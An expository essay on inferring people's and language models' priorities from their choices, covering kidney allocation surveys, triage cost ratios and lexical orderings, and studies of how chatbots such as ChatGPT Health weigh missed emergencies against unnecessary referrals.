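Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity remains even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They divide the person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. They prove that for any reward function, some planner would produce her behaviour.

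Suppose the surgical team always operates on the soldier first, then the prisoner, then the civilian. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The surgeons want to treat their own force first and then go by greatest gain, and they do so competently.
- They want the exact reverse and always do the opposite of what they want.
- They want nothing and follow a fixed routine.
- They want only to perform whatever actions they happen to perform.

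Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. They conjecture that the last two can be simpler than the truth, because they leave out the surgeons' real biases, which take a lot of information to describe. They support this with evidence of how intricate and variable human judgments of rationality are.

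Armstrong and Mindermann present the result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is loose, because what the surgeons want is a fact about them, and discovering it would not show that they are right to want it. But the observer still needs an assumption that cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone, such as "experienced surgeons usually do what they are trying to do". Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and infer that people must share some of them, since we constantly interpret one another and often agree in our interpretations.

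Most people would accept the assumption that surgeons don't systematically do the opposite of what they want. This rules out the strangest explanations, but it doesn't distinguish the two doctors in the table, because the second doctor is also doing what she thinks best and has only misjudged the risk.

### Why hard cases reveal more

Doctors' priorities show most clearly in decisions where they can't be sure of the right answer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If her tests were perfect, she would treat every patient who was having one and nobody else, whether her cost ratio k was 2 or 200. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can determine k under these conditions, however many decisions it analyses. When the tests leave doubt, she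 starts treating once the probability of a heart attack reaches some threshold, and k can be calculated from that threshold.

They also work out how many decisions are enough. To find the threshold to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, an observer needs at least

m = ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how densely patients' risks are packed around the threshold. If risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and about 185 decisions would locate the threshold to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 0.167, that puts k between roughly 4.4 and 5.8. At a hospital where most patients are obviously ill or obviously well, d might be 0.1, and the same precision would take about 1,850 decisions.

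The method can work despite some bad decision-making. A rushed doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, so her choices seem erratic to anyone who has the full chart. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements alone and find a consistent threshold. Under further conditions, the observer can recover the threshold without knowing which data she ignored, but this requires records of many more decisions.

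But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor makes the best possible use of the information she considers. Their method would return k = 5 for the doctor with k = 10 who underestimates every risk. The method also requires the observer to know the true risks, which they acknowledge is rare.

An extension estimates a separate threshold for each group of patients. Laidlaw and Russell suggest comparing patients with and without insurance, and the same test could compare soldiers with civilians. Comparing referral rates would be misleading, since a doctor might refer more soldiers only because they were more badly hurt. If she refers soldiers whose risk is above 5% and civilians only above 20%, their k values are 19 and 4. She may care much less about missing an emergency in a civilian, or an unnecessary civilian referral may be a greater burden, perhaps because the hospital has to arrange an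 interpreter and a journey home. Her referrals can't separate these explanations because they show only how bad she considers one error relative to the other.

### Inferring a lexical ordering

A cost ratio assumes that enough of one harm can outweigh another. Some priorities are instead lexical, meaning that a lower-ranked criterion matters only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for recovering such orderings from choices between pairs of options. The model learns the criteria, their order, and how large a difference must be to break a tie.

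People are inconsistent, so the method works with probabilities. For two criteria:

P(x preferred to y) = P(first criterion favours x) + P(first criterion ties) × P(second criterion favours x)

Suppose the first criterion favours patient x with probability 0.3, favours y with probability 0.1 and ties with probability 0.6. If the second criterion breaks ties in favour of x half the time, x goes first with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. A training program adjusts the criteria and tolerances to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

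Hüyük and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cancer patients. Chemotherapy shrank the tumour but also lowered the white blood cell count. The simulated clinicians' first priority was to keep the average count above a safe level, and their second was to minimise the tumour, but they chose at random half the time. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of treatment histories. After learning from these comparisons, the lexical method predicted 92.4% of the expert's further choices. A method that inferred a single score from the same comparisons predicted 89.1%, and one that inferred a score from the clinicians' treatments predicted 88.1%.

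The advantage is modest, and the expert's choices came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The researchers also used the inferred priorities to plan new treatments. By the expert's criteria, these were preferable to the clinicians' own treatments 71.5% of the time. The figure was 55.7% for a model that copied the clinicians and 75.1% for the best possible plan. Inferring the aim behind imperfect decisions can therefore produce better decisions than copying them, if the observer correctly assumes how the aim is structured.

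The second test used real records of liver transplants in the United States in 2019. It covered 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers, which yielded about 2.45 million comparisons between the patient who received a liver and others who could have. The researchers measured need by how many days a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how many days the transplant would add. They fitted both kinds of model:

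- The single score gave a fixed exchange rate, with one day's difference in need worth about 1.6 days of benefit.
- The lexical model put need first. Once one patient's need exceeded another's by more than 65 days, no difference in benefit could compensate.

Part of that contrast is due to the models. A single score of this kind cannot represent a limit of 65 days, so fitting such a score could not have revealed it.

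Hüyük and colleagues explain the lexical result by how the system works. The allocation rules offer each liver according to a score that measures only how sick patients are. Clinicians can then decline the offer and wait for a liver that would help their patient more. Need comes first in the data because the procedure considers it first. The method has recovered a real priority, but it is mainly that of the offer rules. A surgeon who thought benefit should come first would have worked within the same rules and contributed to the same pattern.

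### When two rules fit the same records

Records can also fail to distinguish two orderings because the cases that would separate them are rare. Suppose a field hospital has records of 100 cases in which a soldier and a civilian needed the same surgeon. In 90 cases, the soldier was the more urgent patient and the team treated the soldier first. In the other 10, the civilian was more urgent.

| Number of pairs | More urgent patient | "Soldiers first" selects | "Most urgent first" selects |
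|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Soldier | Soldier | Soldier |
| 10 | Civilian | Soldier | Civilian |

Military status and urgency are confounded, meaning they go together so often that either could explain the choices. If the team treated the civilian first in seven of the last 10 pairs, "most urgent first" matches 97 of the 100 decisions and "soldiers first" matches 93, and a developer might be satisfied with either score.

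The 10 pairs can still be strong evidence. If the team departs from its rule at random one time in ten, the seven-to-three split is about 6,500 times more probable under "most urgent first". The other 90 pairs don't affect that comparison, and 900 more like them wouldn't either.

A third rule may fit better than both. If the three civilians who had to wait were only slightly more urgent than the soldiers, "soldiers first, unless the civilian is much more urgent" matches all 100 decisions. Ten pairs are too few to tell how much more urgent a civilian has to be.

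The urgency column could be wrong as well. A nurse who fills in the chart after the operation may, in good faith, rate the patient who went first as more urgent. "Most urgent first" would then match nearly every decision the team made, whatever its real priority. Surgeons also notice things that nobody writes down, such as how pale a casualty looks. If soldiers tended to look worse than their charts suggest, a model could wrongly infer that surgeons favour soldiers, when the surgeons were responding to how ill the soldiers looked.

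A mistake that barely affects accuracy on the old records can matter much more elsewhere. Suppose the team actually treats the more urgent patient first, and the hospital moves to a town where the civilian is the more urgent patient in half of all pairs. A model that had learned "soldiers first" would contradict the team's rule half the time.

### Patients missing from the records

Medical rules of eligibility, which determine whom a field hospital may admit, add a problem that better charts inside the hospital can't solve. Suppose 100 soldiers and 100 civilians come to the gate in one month with the same mix of injuries, and 40 in each group are in grave danger. The hospital admits every soldier but only 20 civilians, all from the 40 in danger. Inside, the surgeons treat patients strictly in order of urgency.

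Of everyone who came to the gate, all the soldiers got surgery but only a fifth of the civilians did. A model trained on these records to predict who got surgery will learn to put soldiers first.

A developer who uses only the ward records will find something close to the opposite. Every civilian on the ward is in grave danger, but only 40% of the soldiers are. If we pair a random civilian with a random soldier, the surgeons put the civilian first in the 60% of pairs where the soldier is not in grave danger and in about half of the rest, or about 80% in total. Without a reliable measure of urgency, a model would learn to put civilians first.

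The same hospital's records can therefore yield either ordering, although its surgeons hold neither. "Soldiers first" is the priority of whoever wrote the admission rules, much as the 65-day limit in the liver data comes largely from the offer rules. Nobody chose "civilians first", which appears because the hospital turned away every civilian with a lighter wound.

The 80 civilians outside are also missing from any model that predicts survival, because the hospital has no record of whether they lived or how they would have done with surgery. To learn about the surgeons' priorities, a researcher would need a log of everyone who came to the gate and, for each person turned away, who refused them and under which order.

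## Can it be learned from people's judgments about test cases?

Hospital records cover only the patients who arrived. Researchers can instead invent patients and ask people to choose between them. In a survey about soldiers and civilians, they could make the civilian the more urgent patient in exactly half the pairs, describe every patient in the same terms, and include patients a real hospital would have turned away. But because the patients aren't real, an answer shows only what someone thinks about a case on a screen. The same person might act differently in a field hospital with comrades watching.

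Some developers have asked specialists to judge such cases. Michael and Susan Anderson's programs MedEthEx and GenEth derived rules for ranking conflicting duties from ethicists' verdicts on cases. The medicine-reminder robot got its thresholds for contacting the doctor in much the same way. Another program, METHAD, learned from clinical ethics cases. Researchers working on kidney transplants have mostly asked the public.

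### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues, who used weights on patients to break ties in a kidney exchange, got those weights from pairwise comparisons. Each question showed two patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. The researchers analysed the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a game between two players. Every patient i has a score pᵢ, and the chance that a respondent chooses i over j is

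P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A patient with a score of 3 should therefore be chosen over a patient with a score of 1 in three out of four comparisons. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so scores of 30 and 10 give the same prediction.

In an example from the researchers, 100 people compare each pair of patients a, b and c. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With a's score set to 1, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. These scores predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. The match isn't exact because the model has only two free numbers to fit three results, but it does predict each patient's total wins: 135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c.

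A score reflects how reliably people choose a patient, not how much better they think the choice is. If all 100 people thought a's claim was very slightly stronger than b's, all 100 would choose a, and the fitted ratio of a's score to b's would grow without limit. A ratio of about 1.75 therefore doesn't show that giving a the kidney is 1.75 times as valuable as giving it to b.

### Eight invented patients

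To decide which patient attributes to include before writing any comparisons, Freedman and colleagues surveyed 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They asked each person to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as an attribute to consider and 10 times as one to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for aspects of health that people are generally thought to control, such as diet and drug use, 44 and 9 for other health problems, and 18 and 5 for having dependents. The researchers kept the top three categories.

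This step strongly affected the final ordering, because any attribute the researchers dropped got no weight, whatever people answered later. The wording also affected the responses. The instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to name it. Only nine people suggested considering criminal records, but more might have said yes if the researchers had asked directly.

Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either once a month or five times a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. The 8,092 answers produced the scores below. The last column, added for illustration, is a weighted score with 4 points for being 30, 3 for drinking rarely and 2 for having no cancer.

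| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Bradley-Terry score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 1.000 | 9 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 0.236 | 7 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 0.103 | 6 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 0.070 | 5 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 0.036 | 4 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 0.024 | 3 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 0.011 | 2 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 0.003 | 0 |

The points reproduce the order of the scores, but no lexical ordering of the three criteria does. If age came first, every 30-year-old would rank above every 70-year-old, but the 70-year-old who rarely drank and had no cancer has almost twice the score of the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer. If drinking came first, that 70-year-old would rank above the 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer, and if cancer came first, that heavy drinker would rank above the 30-year-old who rarely drank but had cancer. The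 scores show the reverse in both cases. In the pooled answers, age counts most, but drinking and cancer together outweigh it.

A group's pooled choices can show a trade-off like this even if every member uses a lexical ordering. Suppose that 40 people in 100 go by age first and then drinking, 35 go by drinking first and then age, and 25 go by cancer first and then age. When the 70-year-old with no other drawback is compared with the 30-year-old with both, the second and third groups choose the older patient, who wins by 60 to 40. The majority's choices in the other pairs also match the table. So we can't tell from the pooled scores whether individual respondents weigh criteria against each other.

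### Which comparisons reveal an ordering?

In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient does at least as well as the other on all three criteria. Anyone who thinks that youth, rare drinking and good health count in a patient's favour should choose the same patient in those pairs, however they rank the criteria. The criteria conflict only in the other nine pairs, such as a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank.

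The rule "age first, then drinking, then cancer" gives the same answer as the 4-3-2 points in 27 of the 28 pairs. The two rules disagree only on the choice between the 70-year-old with no other drawback and the 30-year-old with both of the others. A model could therefore predict 96% of a respondent's answers and still be wrong about whether she ever lets other criteria outweigh age.

The Bradley-Terry model does get some information from the 19 one-sided pairs, because real answers vary. Its scores imply that about 19% of respondents would choose a 30-year-old with cancer over an otherwise identical one without it, while only about 7% would choose a 70-year-old over an otherwise identical 30-year-old. The model therefore gives age more weight. This is reasonable if the unusual answers are mistakes and people make fewer mistakes on criteria they care about. But a respondent could choose the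 cancer patient deliberately, perhaps because that patient has already suffered more, and the model would treat that choice the same way as a mistake.

To rank a new kind of patient, developers need a score for each criterion as well as each profile. They might assume that each drawback multiplies the score by a fixed factor. In the table, cancer alone reduces the top score to 0.236 and heavy drinking alone reduces it to 0.103, so the two together should reduce it to about 0.024. That patient's score in the survey was 0.036, which suggests that a drawback lowers the score by a somewhat smaller proportion when the patient already has another. Scoring a 50-year-old would require a further assumption, because nobody in the survey judged a patient aged between 30 and 70.

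### From scores to transplants

Freedman and colleagues tested the scores in a simulated exchange, over 20 runs of five years each. The program matched about 61.7% of the pairs of patients and donors with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the program used them, it matched patients of the top-scoring kind nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-scoring kind.

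Almost all of the effect fell on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Other pairs could usually find a match whatever their score. Blood type therefore largely determined whom the scores affected, although none of the survey's questions about age, drinking and cancer mentioned it.

The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. If the weights only break ties and their order is right, it matters little that Bradley-Terry scores don't measure importance.

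If the program could use the scores to decide how many people to save, one 30-year-old with no drawbacks would outweigh four who had had skin cancer, since four times 0.236 is less than 1. The researchers thought this use inappropriate because nobody had answered a question about saving different numbers of patients. They also described the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend its weights for real exchanges, which would need input from patients, donors and surgeons, and expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission.

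A single set of scores also hides disagreement. The scores imply that about 40% of respondents would choose the 70-year-old with no other drawback over the 30-year-old heavy drinker without cancer, but a program that breaks ties by score would always choose the 30-year-old.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same survey to build a version that gives minority views some influence. This version assumes that each respondent has her own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and estimates how those weights vary across the population. Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, the program draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The more common views therefore usually prevail, but not always.

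In simulations, the new program's recipients came higher on average in the drawn rankings than recipients chosen using one set of scores or none, and the number of transplants did not fall. The higher rankings were almost guaranteed, because Freedman judged each donation by the weights that the new program had used to choose it, and the other programs did not use them. The experiment shows that such a system can run without reducing the number of transplants, but not whether the respondents would want a random draw to decide whose values apply to a patient.

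### Changed answers and forced choices

In the kidney survey, each respondent saw the pair that separates "age first" from the points system only once. One answer isn't enough, because people don't always make the same choice when asked again. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues in which many people changed their choice when shown the same comparison at a different time. The more difficult people found a comparison, the less stable their answers were. This is a problem for researchers because comparisons that set criteria against each other tend to be difficult.

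*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used more answers from each person. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, with about 60 choices in each, and six of the cases appeared repeatedly. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than 300 answers. They analysed data sets of 30 and 80 people, in which the patients differed in such things as drinking and dependents.

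Models fitted to one person at a time correctly predicted 89% to 92% of the choices the researchers had held back for testing. Models fitted to everybody at once did about as well, at 87% to 92%. The researchers also gave the group models data on how consistently each participant had answered the repeated cases. This raised accuracy in four of six tests and lowered it in the other two, each time by less than one percentage point.

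An accuracy of 90% is hard to interpret on its own. The researchers generated most of the cases at random, and some random pairs are easy because nearly every factor favors the same patient. If 70% of the cases were easy and a model got all of them right, it would need to get only two-thirds of the difficult ones right to reach 90%. But 90% may also be as good as a model can do. Suppose a respondent has a settled view about every case but mistakenly gives the opposite answer one time in ten. She will give the same answer to a repeated case only 82% of the time, and a model that had recovered her view perfectly would still mispredict a tenth of her answers.

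Asking someone the same question several times helps to identify slips, because her usual answer will emerge. It doesn't help in the same way if she has changed her mind, because her most frequent answer may be the one she has given up. Four of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions while explaining them. One said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Researchers who want considered judgments would presumably prefer the later answer, but averaging over sessions would give both equal weight.

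Other people have no view to recover. McElfresh and colleagues studied this indecision by letting respondents ask for a coin flip instead of choosing a patient. Most surveys require a choice, which can make two different groups look alike. If 100 people all think that two patients have equal claims, about 50 will pick each. If 50 people firmly favour one patient and 50 firmly favour the other, the result is about the same, and so are the Bradley-Terry scores. Tossing a coin would satisfy everyone in the first group, but half of the second would think the hospital had chosen the wrong patient.

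Some interviewees were undecided because they lacked information about the patients, and they said that more information might change their decision. A respondent who lacks a detail, such as the age of a patient's children, may guess it, and may guess differently the next time.

### The same answer for different reasons

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 to learn how people reach these decisions. They asked each participant which facts about a patient should count, then asked them to choose between the patients in three pairs and explain why. The patients differed in years of life gained from the transplant, dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The researchers designed the first pair so that two facts the participant had called relevant favored different patients. They took the other two pairs from Boerstler's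 study because many people had changed their answers to them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

People who agreed that drinking should count against a patient had different reasons. Some expected a heavy drinker to take worse care of the new kidney, and others thought he was partly responsible for his condition. Both groups would favour the rare drinker in every pair in the earlier kidney survey, so the survey could not distinguish them. A survey could do so by including a patient who drank heavily for years and then stopped with treatment. Someone concerned about care of the kidney might rank him close to a lifelong rare drinker, while someone who holds him responsible might still rank him lower.

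Age raises the same problem. Many participants used it to estimate how many years a patient would gain from a transplant. If they had a direct forecast of those years, some might stop caring about age altogether. A program that had learned "prefer the young" from their answers and also used the forecast would count those years twice.

Simple weighted scores also fail to capture how some participants used the facts. Half of the participants applied thresholds or something similar. For example, one saw a large difference between having no dependents and having one, but none between one and two. A score that adds a fixed number of points per child can't represent that view. Others counted dependents only if they were young children. Several counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. That threshold came partly from the researchers, who had told them at the start of the interview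 that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

Participants also ignored small differences. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and chose the patient who would gain more years of life. This is a sensible way to simplify a decision, but it can produce choices that no single ranking fits, as happened when close gains counted as tied. A model may therefore treat a respondent's answers as inconsistent even if she follows her own rule perfectly.

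When the facts favored different choices, some participants decided by the most important one, while others counted points. Most said that weighting the criteria was close to what they did, but they could say only which weights were larger, not what the numbers were. This supports learning from choices, since software can estimate weights that people can't state. But the estimates will be misleading if the model assumes the wrong kind of rule.

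A more flexible model can learn thresholds and exceptions without anyone writing them in. Sheraz and colleagues used such models, including a neural network. Keswani and colleagues object that these models handle information differently from people, so people may not trust explanations produced afterwards. One of their participants worried that an AI would set priorities differently because it would not share the participant's thought process. Even a more flexible model can't distinguish the two views about drinking unless the test cases include patients who have stopped.

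The interviews show that people reason in these ways, but 20 people and three comparisons are too few to show how common each way is. Participants also sometimes confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. These can reasonably differ, since a person might be moved by the fact that a patient has children and still think a hospital should ignore it.

Researchers could instead ask people about policies directly. According to Keswani and colleagues, Johnston and colleagues had people compare policies that differed in their overall benefit and in their effects on welfare, and extended this work to priorities for COVID-19 patients. In the earlier ventilator example, a respondent might choose between a policy with 728 expected survivors and one with 656 that doubles the frailest patients' chance of survival. She would see the total consequences, which she can't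 see when judging one pair at a time, but she would depend on the researchers to choose which consequences to display.

### Does any one principle override the rest?

Some people seem to rank criteria lexically, or nearly so. One interviewee put years of life first and considered dependents only when patients were close on that measure. Another gave priority to waiting time but would let someone with a year to live go ahead of someone less sick who had waited ten years.

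Researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville studied a similar question in military decisions. They had earlier fitted a model to experts' judgments of historical operations, in which civilian casualties outweighed everything else. For their later Relative Ethical Violation model, published in the *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*, they chose four principles: sparing civilians, using force only when necessary, keeping it proportionate, and fighting only with a reasonable prospect of success. They wrote six scenarios, one for each pair of principles. In each, a commander had two plans, each of which violated one of the two principles.

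In one scenario, enemy troops have occupied a border village. A ground assault would retake it but cause about 700 civilian casualties. An air strike on a base across the border would also force the troops out, causing about 5,000 combatant casualties and no civilian casualties, but it would escalate the conflict.

The researchers collected judgments from 141 people, of whom 51 had military training or experience, 35 had a background in the humanities, counselling or a related field, and 55 had neither. They treated the first two groups as experts and used a program to search for the weights that best matched those groups' judgments. The search produced weights of 1.00 for sparing civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for the prospect of success. The researchers concluded that harm to civilians was important but not overwhelmingly dominant. A version of the model based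 only on sparing civilians matched about 31% of the experts' verdicts, compared with 47% for the fitted weights.

This doesn't rule out a lexical ordering. In three of the six scenarios, neither plan violated the principle of sparing civilians, so the civilians-only version scored them as a draw, an answer that experts seldom gave. A lexical ordering would have compared the plans on the next principle. The ordering "civilians, then necessity, then proportionality, then prospect of success" gives the same verdict as the fitted weights in all six scenarios. If every violation counts as 1, the two rules would give the same verdict even if one plan violated only the civilian principle and the other violated all three of the remaining principles, because 0.65 + 0.25 + 0 is less than 1.00.

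To tell the rules apart, the researchers would need to test violations of different sizes, such as a slight risk to one civilian set against a hugely disproportionate attack. Someone who ranks the principles lexically would accept the attack to avoid the risk, but someone who weighs them would not.

The answers do count against experts sharing any ordering. Two experts gave the same verdict on a scenario only about 37% of the time, while a program that picked answers at random matched an expert's verdict about 36% of the time. Even the best weights matched no more than half of the experts' verdicts, so they describe a tendency in the group and may describe most of its members poorly.

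## What priorities do language models already show?

When a chatbot tells people whether their symptoms warrant going to hospital, it trades missed emergencies against unnecessary visits. Its answers therefore imply how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, although nobody may have given the underlying language model that ratio. Language models also rank patients, and will usually pick one when asked which of two people should get a kidney.

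### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

ChatGPT Health is a consumer service built on a language model and released in early 2026. Ramaswamy and co-authors tested it that year on written cases whose urgency physicians had judged. It recognized only about 48% of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. It also advised going to hospital in about 10% of the non-emergency cases.

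Yamin and colleagues reused these cases to find out whether ChatGPT Health had failed to recognise emergencies or had given too little weight to missing them. The other models in their main comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the non-emergency cases. If a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, even a model with the worst rate in each range would do less harm overall than ChatGPT Health.

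These percentages are less certain than they look. The main comparison used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. Each underlying case appeared in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and obstacles to getting care, so the 64 emergencies come from four underlying cases. A second comparison used 1,248 cases and counted 640 as emergencies, but for most of those the physicians had been unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department or could see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

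All the models were good at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency from the main comparison, the models gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This was also true of GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference in performance to how the models weighed the two errors.

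### Inferring a model's cost ratio

As with the two doctors described earlier, we can't tell from a language model's decisions alone whether they reflect its priorities or misjudged risks. To separate the two, researchers can ask the model for its estimate of the probability and its decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other.

One case is a 58-year-old ex-smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. In one conversation, the model estimates the probability that he needs emergency care. In another, it answers yes or no to whether he should go to the emergency department. If it estimated 0.15 and answered yes, that would suggest a cost ratio of at least 5.7, by the threshold formula given earlier. Yamin and colleagues fitted a single threshold to each model's answers across all 1,248 cases. Applying that threshold to the model's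 probability estimates generally reproduced 80% to 100% of its decisions.

Researchers tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families, each at three reasoning levels, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. Without instructions about priorities, the models gave moderate to strong weight to avoiding missed emergencies. That weight varied between models and between reasoning levels of the same model.

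Since GPT-5-mini was one of these models, the result seems to conflict with ChatGPT Health's record. This may be partly because the ratio is inferred from the model's own probability estimates, which were poorly calibrated for most models. Suppose a model refers patients only when it puts the risk above 0.20, which implies a ratio of 4. If half the patients it places at 0.20 actually need emergency care, the same decisions would imply a ratio of 1 for a doctor who knew the true risks. A model with a cautious ratio can therefore still miss many emergencies if it underestimates the risk.

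### Changing the ratio with an instruction

Yamin and colleagues then added an instruction in ordinary language, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each with the ratio implied by the model's decisions.

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
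| GPT-5.4 with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with little or no reasoning | Barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes |

Telling GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught on the smaller set by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, the share rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. This is encouraging, but a change of priorities alone would normally lead to more unnecessary referrals, so the improvement on the smaller set suggests that the original decisions were also making poor use of the model's own estimates.

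The study has two caveats. First, even allowing for its low false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, so a strict threshold doesn't fully explain its failures. The service may not have followed any single cost ratio. Second, nobody could reproduce the service exactly, because the version that Ramaswamy's team tested is no longer publicly available and its instructions and safeguards remain undisclosed. The experiments therefore show what the underlying model can do, but they are not an audit of the product.

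A hospital could also use software to apply its priorities instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction. Clinicians would review a modest sample of local cases and choose a target ratio. The software would then find the cut-off on the model's probabilities that produces the least harm at that ratio, and apply it to new patients. This can compensate for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as long as the model still ranks patients well and its errors do not change over time. Yamin and colleagues think a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic could reasonably choose different ratios, and recommend that a system prompt users for the ratio or openly use a cautious default.

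### From unstable answers to consistent ones

A cost ratio can determine when to refer one patient, but not which of two patients should go first. In an early test of that question, *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Harvard physician Isaac Kohane imagined a primary care doctor with one free appointment the next day. The candidates might be a 58-year-old with osteoporosis and high cholesterol and a 72-year-old with poorly controlled diabetes. Kohane chose between the patients in 200 such pairs, then gave the pairs to three models three times each. The table shows the models' average agreement with his choices, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

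| Model | Agreement with Kohane | Agreement with him on hard pairs | Agreement between the model's own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Low agreement between a model's own runs is more informative than low agreement with one doctor, since another doctor might also disagree with him. GPT-4o's runs agreed with each other less than chance would predict, so its answers can hardly have reflected a settled ordering. The models did better on a separate set of 20 pairs from groups with clearly different severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Kohane on every pair in every run, and the other two averaged 0.60 and 0.41. The models seem to have put the seriously ill before the mildly ill, with little ordering beyond that.

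Kohane also asked the models to explain their choices afterwards. For one pair of patients, all three explanations cited the principle of favouring the worst-off, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had put a 43-year-old with breast cancer first, while Gemini Advanced had chosen a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease because of the patient's older age. The principle a model states can therefore be a poor guide to how it ranks patients.

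Kohane also co-authored a larger successor, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), which gave 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 physicians. One dilemma is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or discharge them. The models were much more consistent than those in the earlier study. The researchers asked each question ten times, and in 82% of the cases a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times.

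The physicians were much less united. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models' answers did not vary more in the cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was almost exactly zero). So even if doctors were evenly split between holding a patient and discharging them, a typical model would recommend the same option nearly every time. One doctor might be just as consistent, but patients see many different doctors, while a single model could advise all those patients.

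To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers labelled each option according to whether it promotes, violates or is neutral towards four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They scored the labels 1, −1 and 0, subtracted one option's scores from the other's to get the differences *d*, and fitted the weights *w* in

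log-odds of the first option = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Holding the psychiatric patient, for example, promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharge were neutral on all four principles and the weights were equal, the terms would cancel and the model would be equally likely to choose either option. A model that nearly always chose to hold such patients would need larger weights on the first two principles.

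Most of the models' weights fell within the range found among the physicians. This result depends on how the options were labelled, which is a matter of judgment. Eight other physicians relabelled the options and agreed with the original labels 70% of the time. Most of their disagreements with one another were about whether an option was neutral.

### Kidneys, drinking and blame

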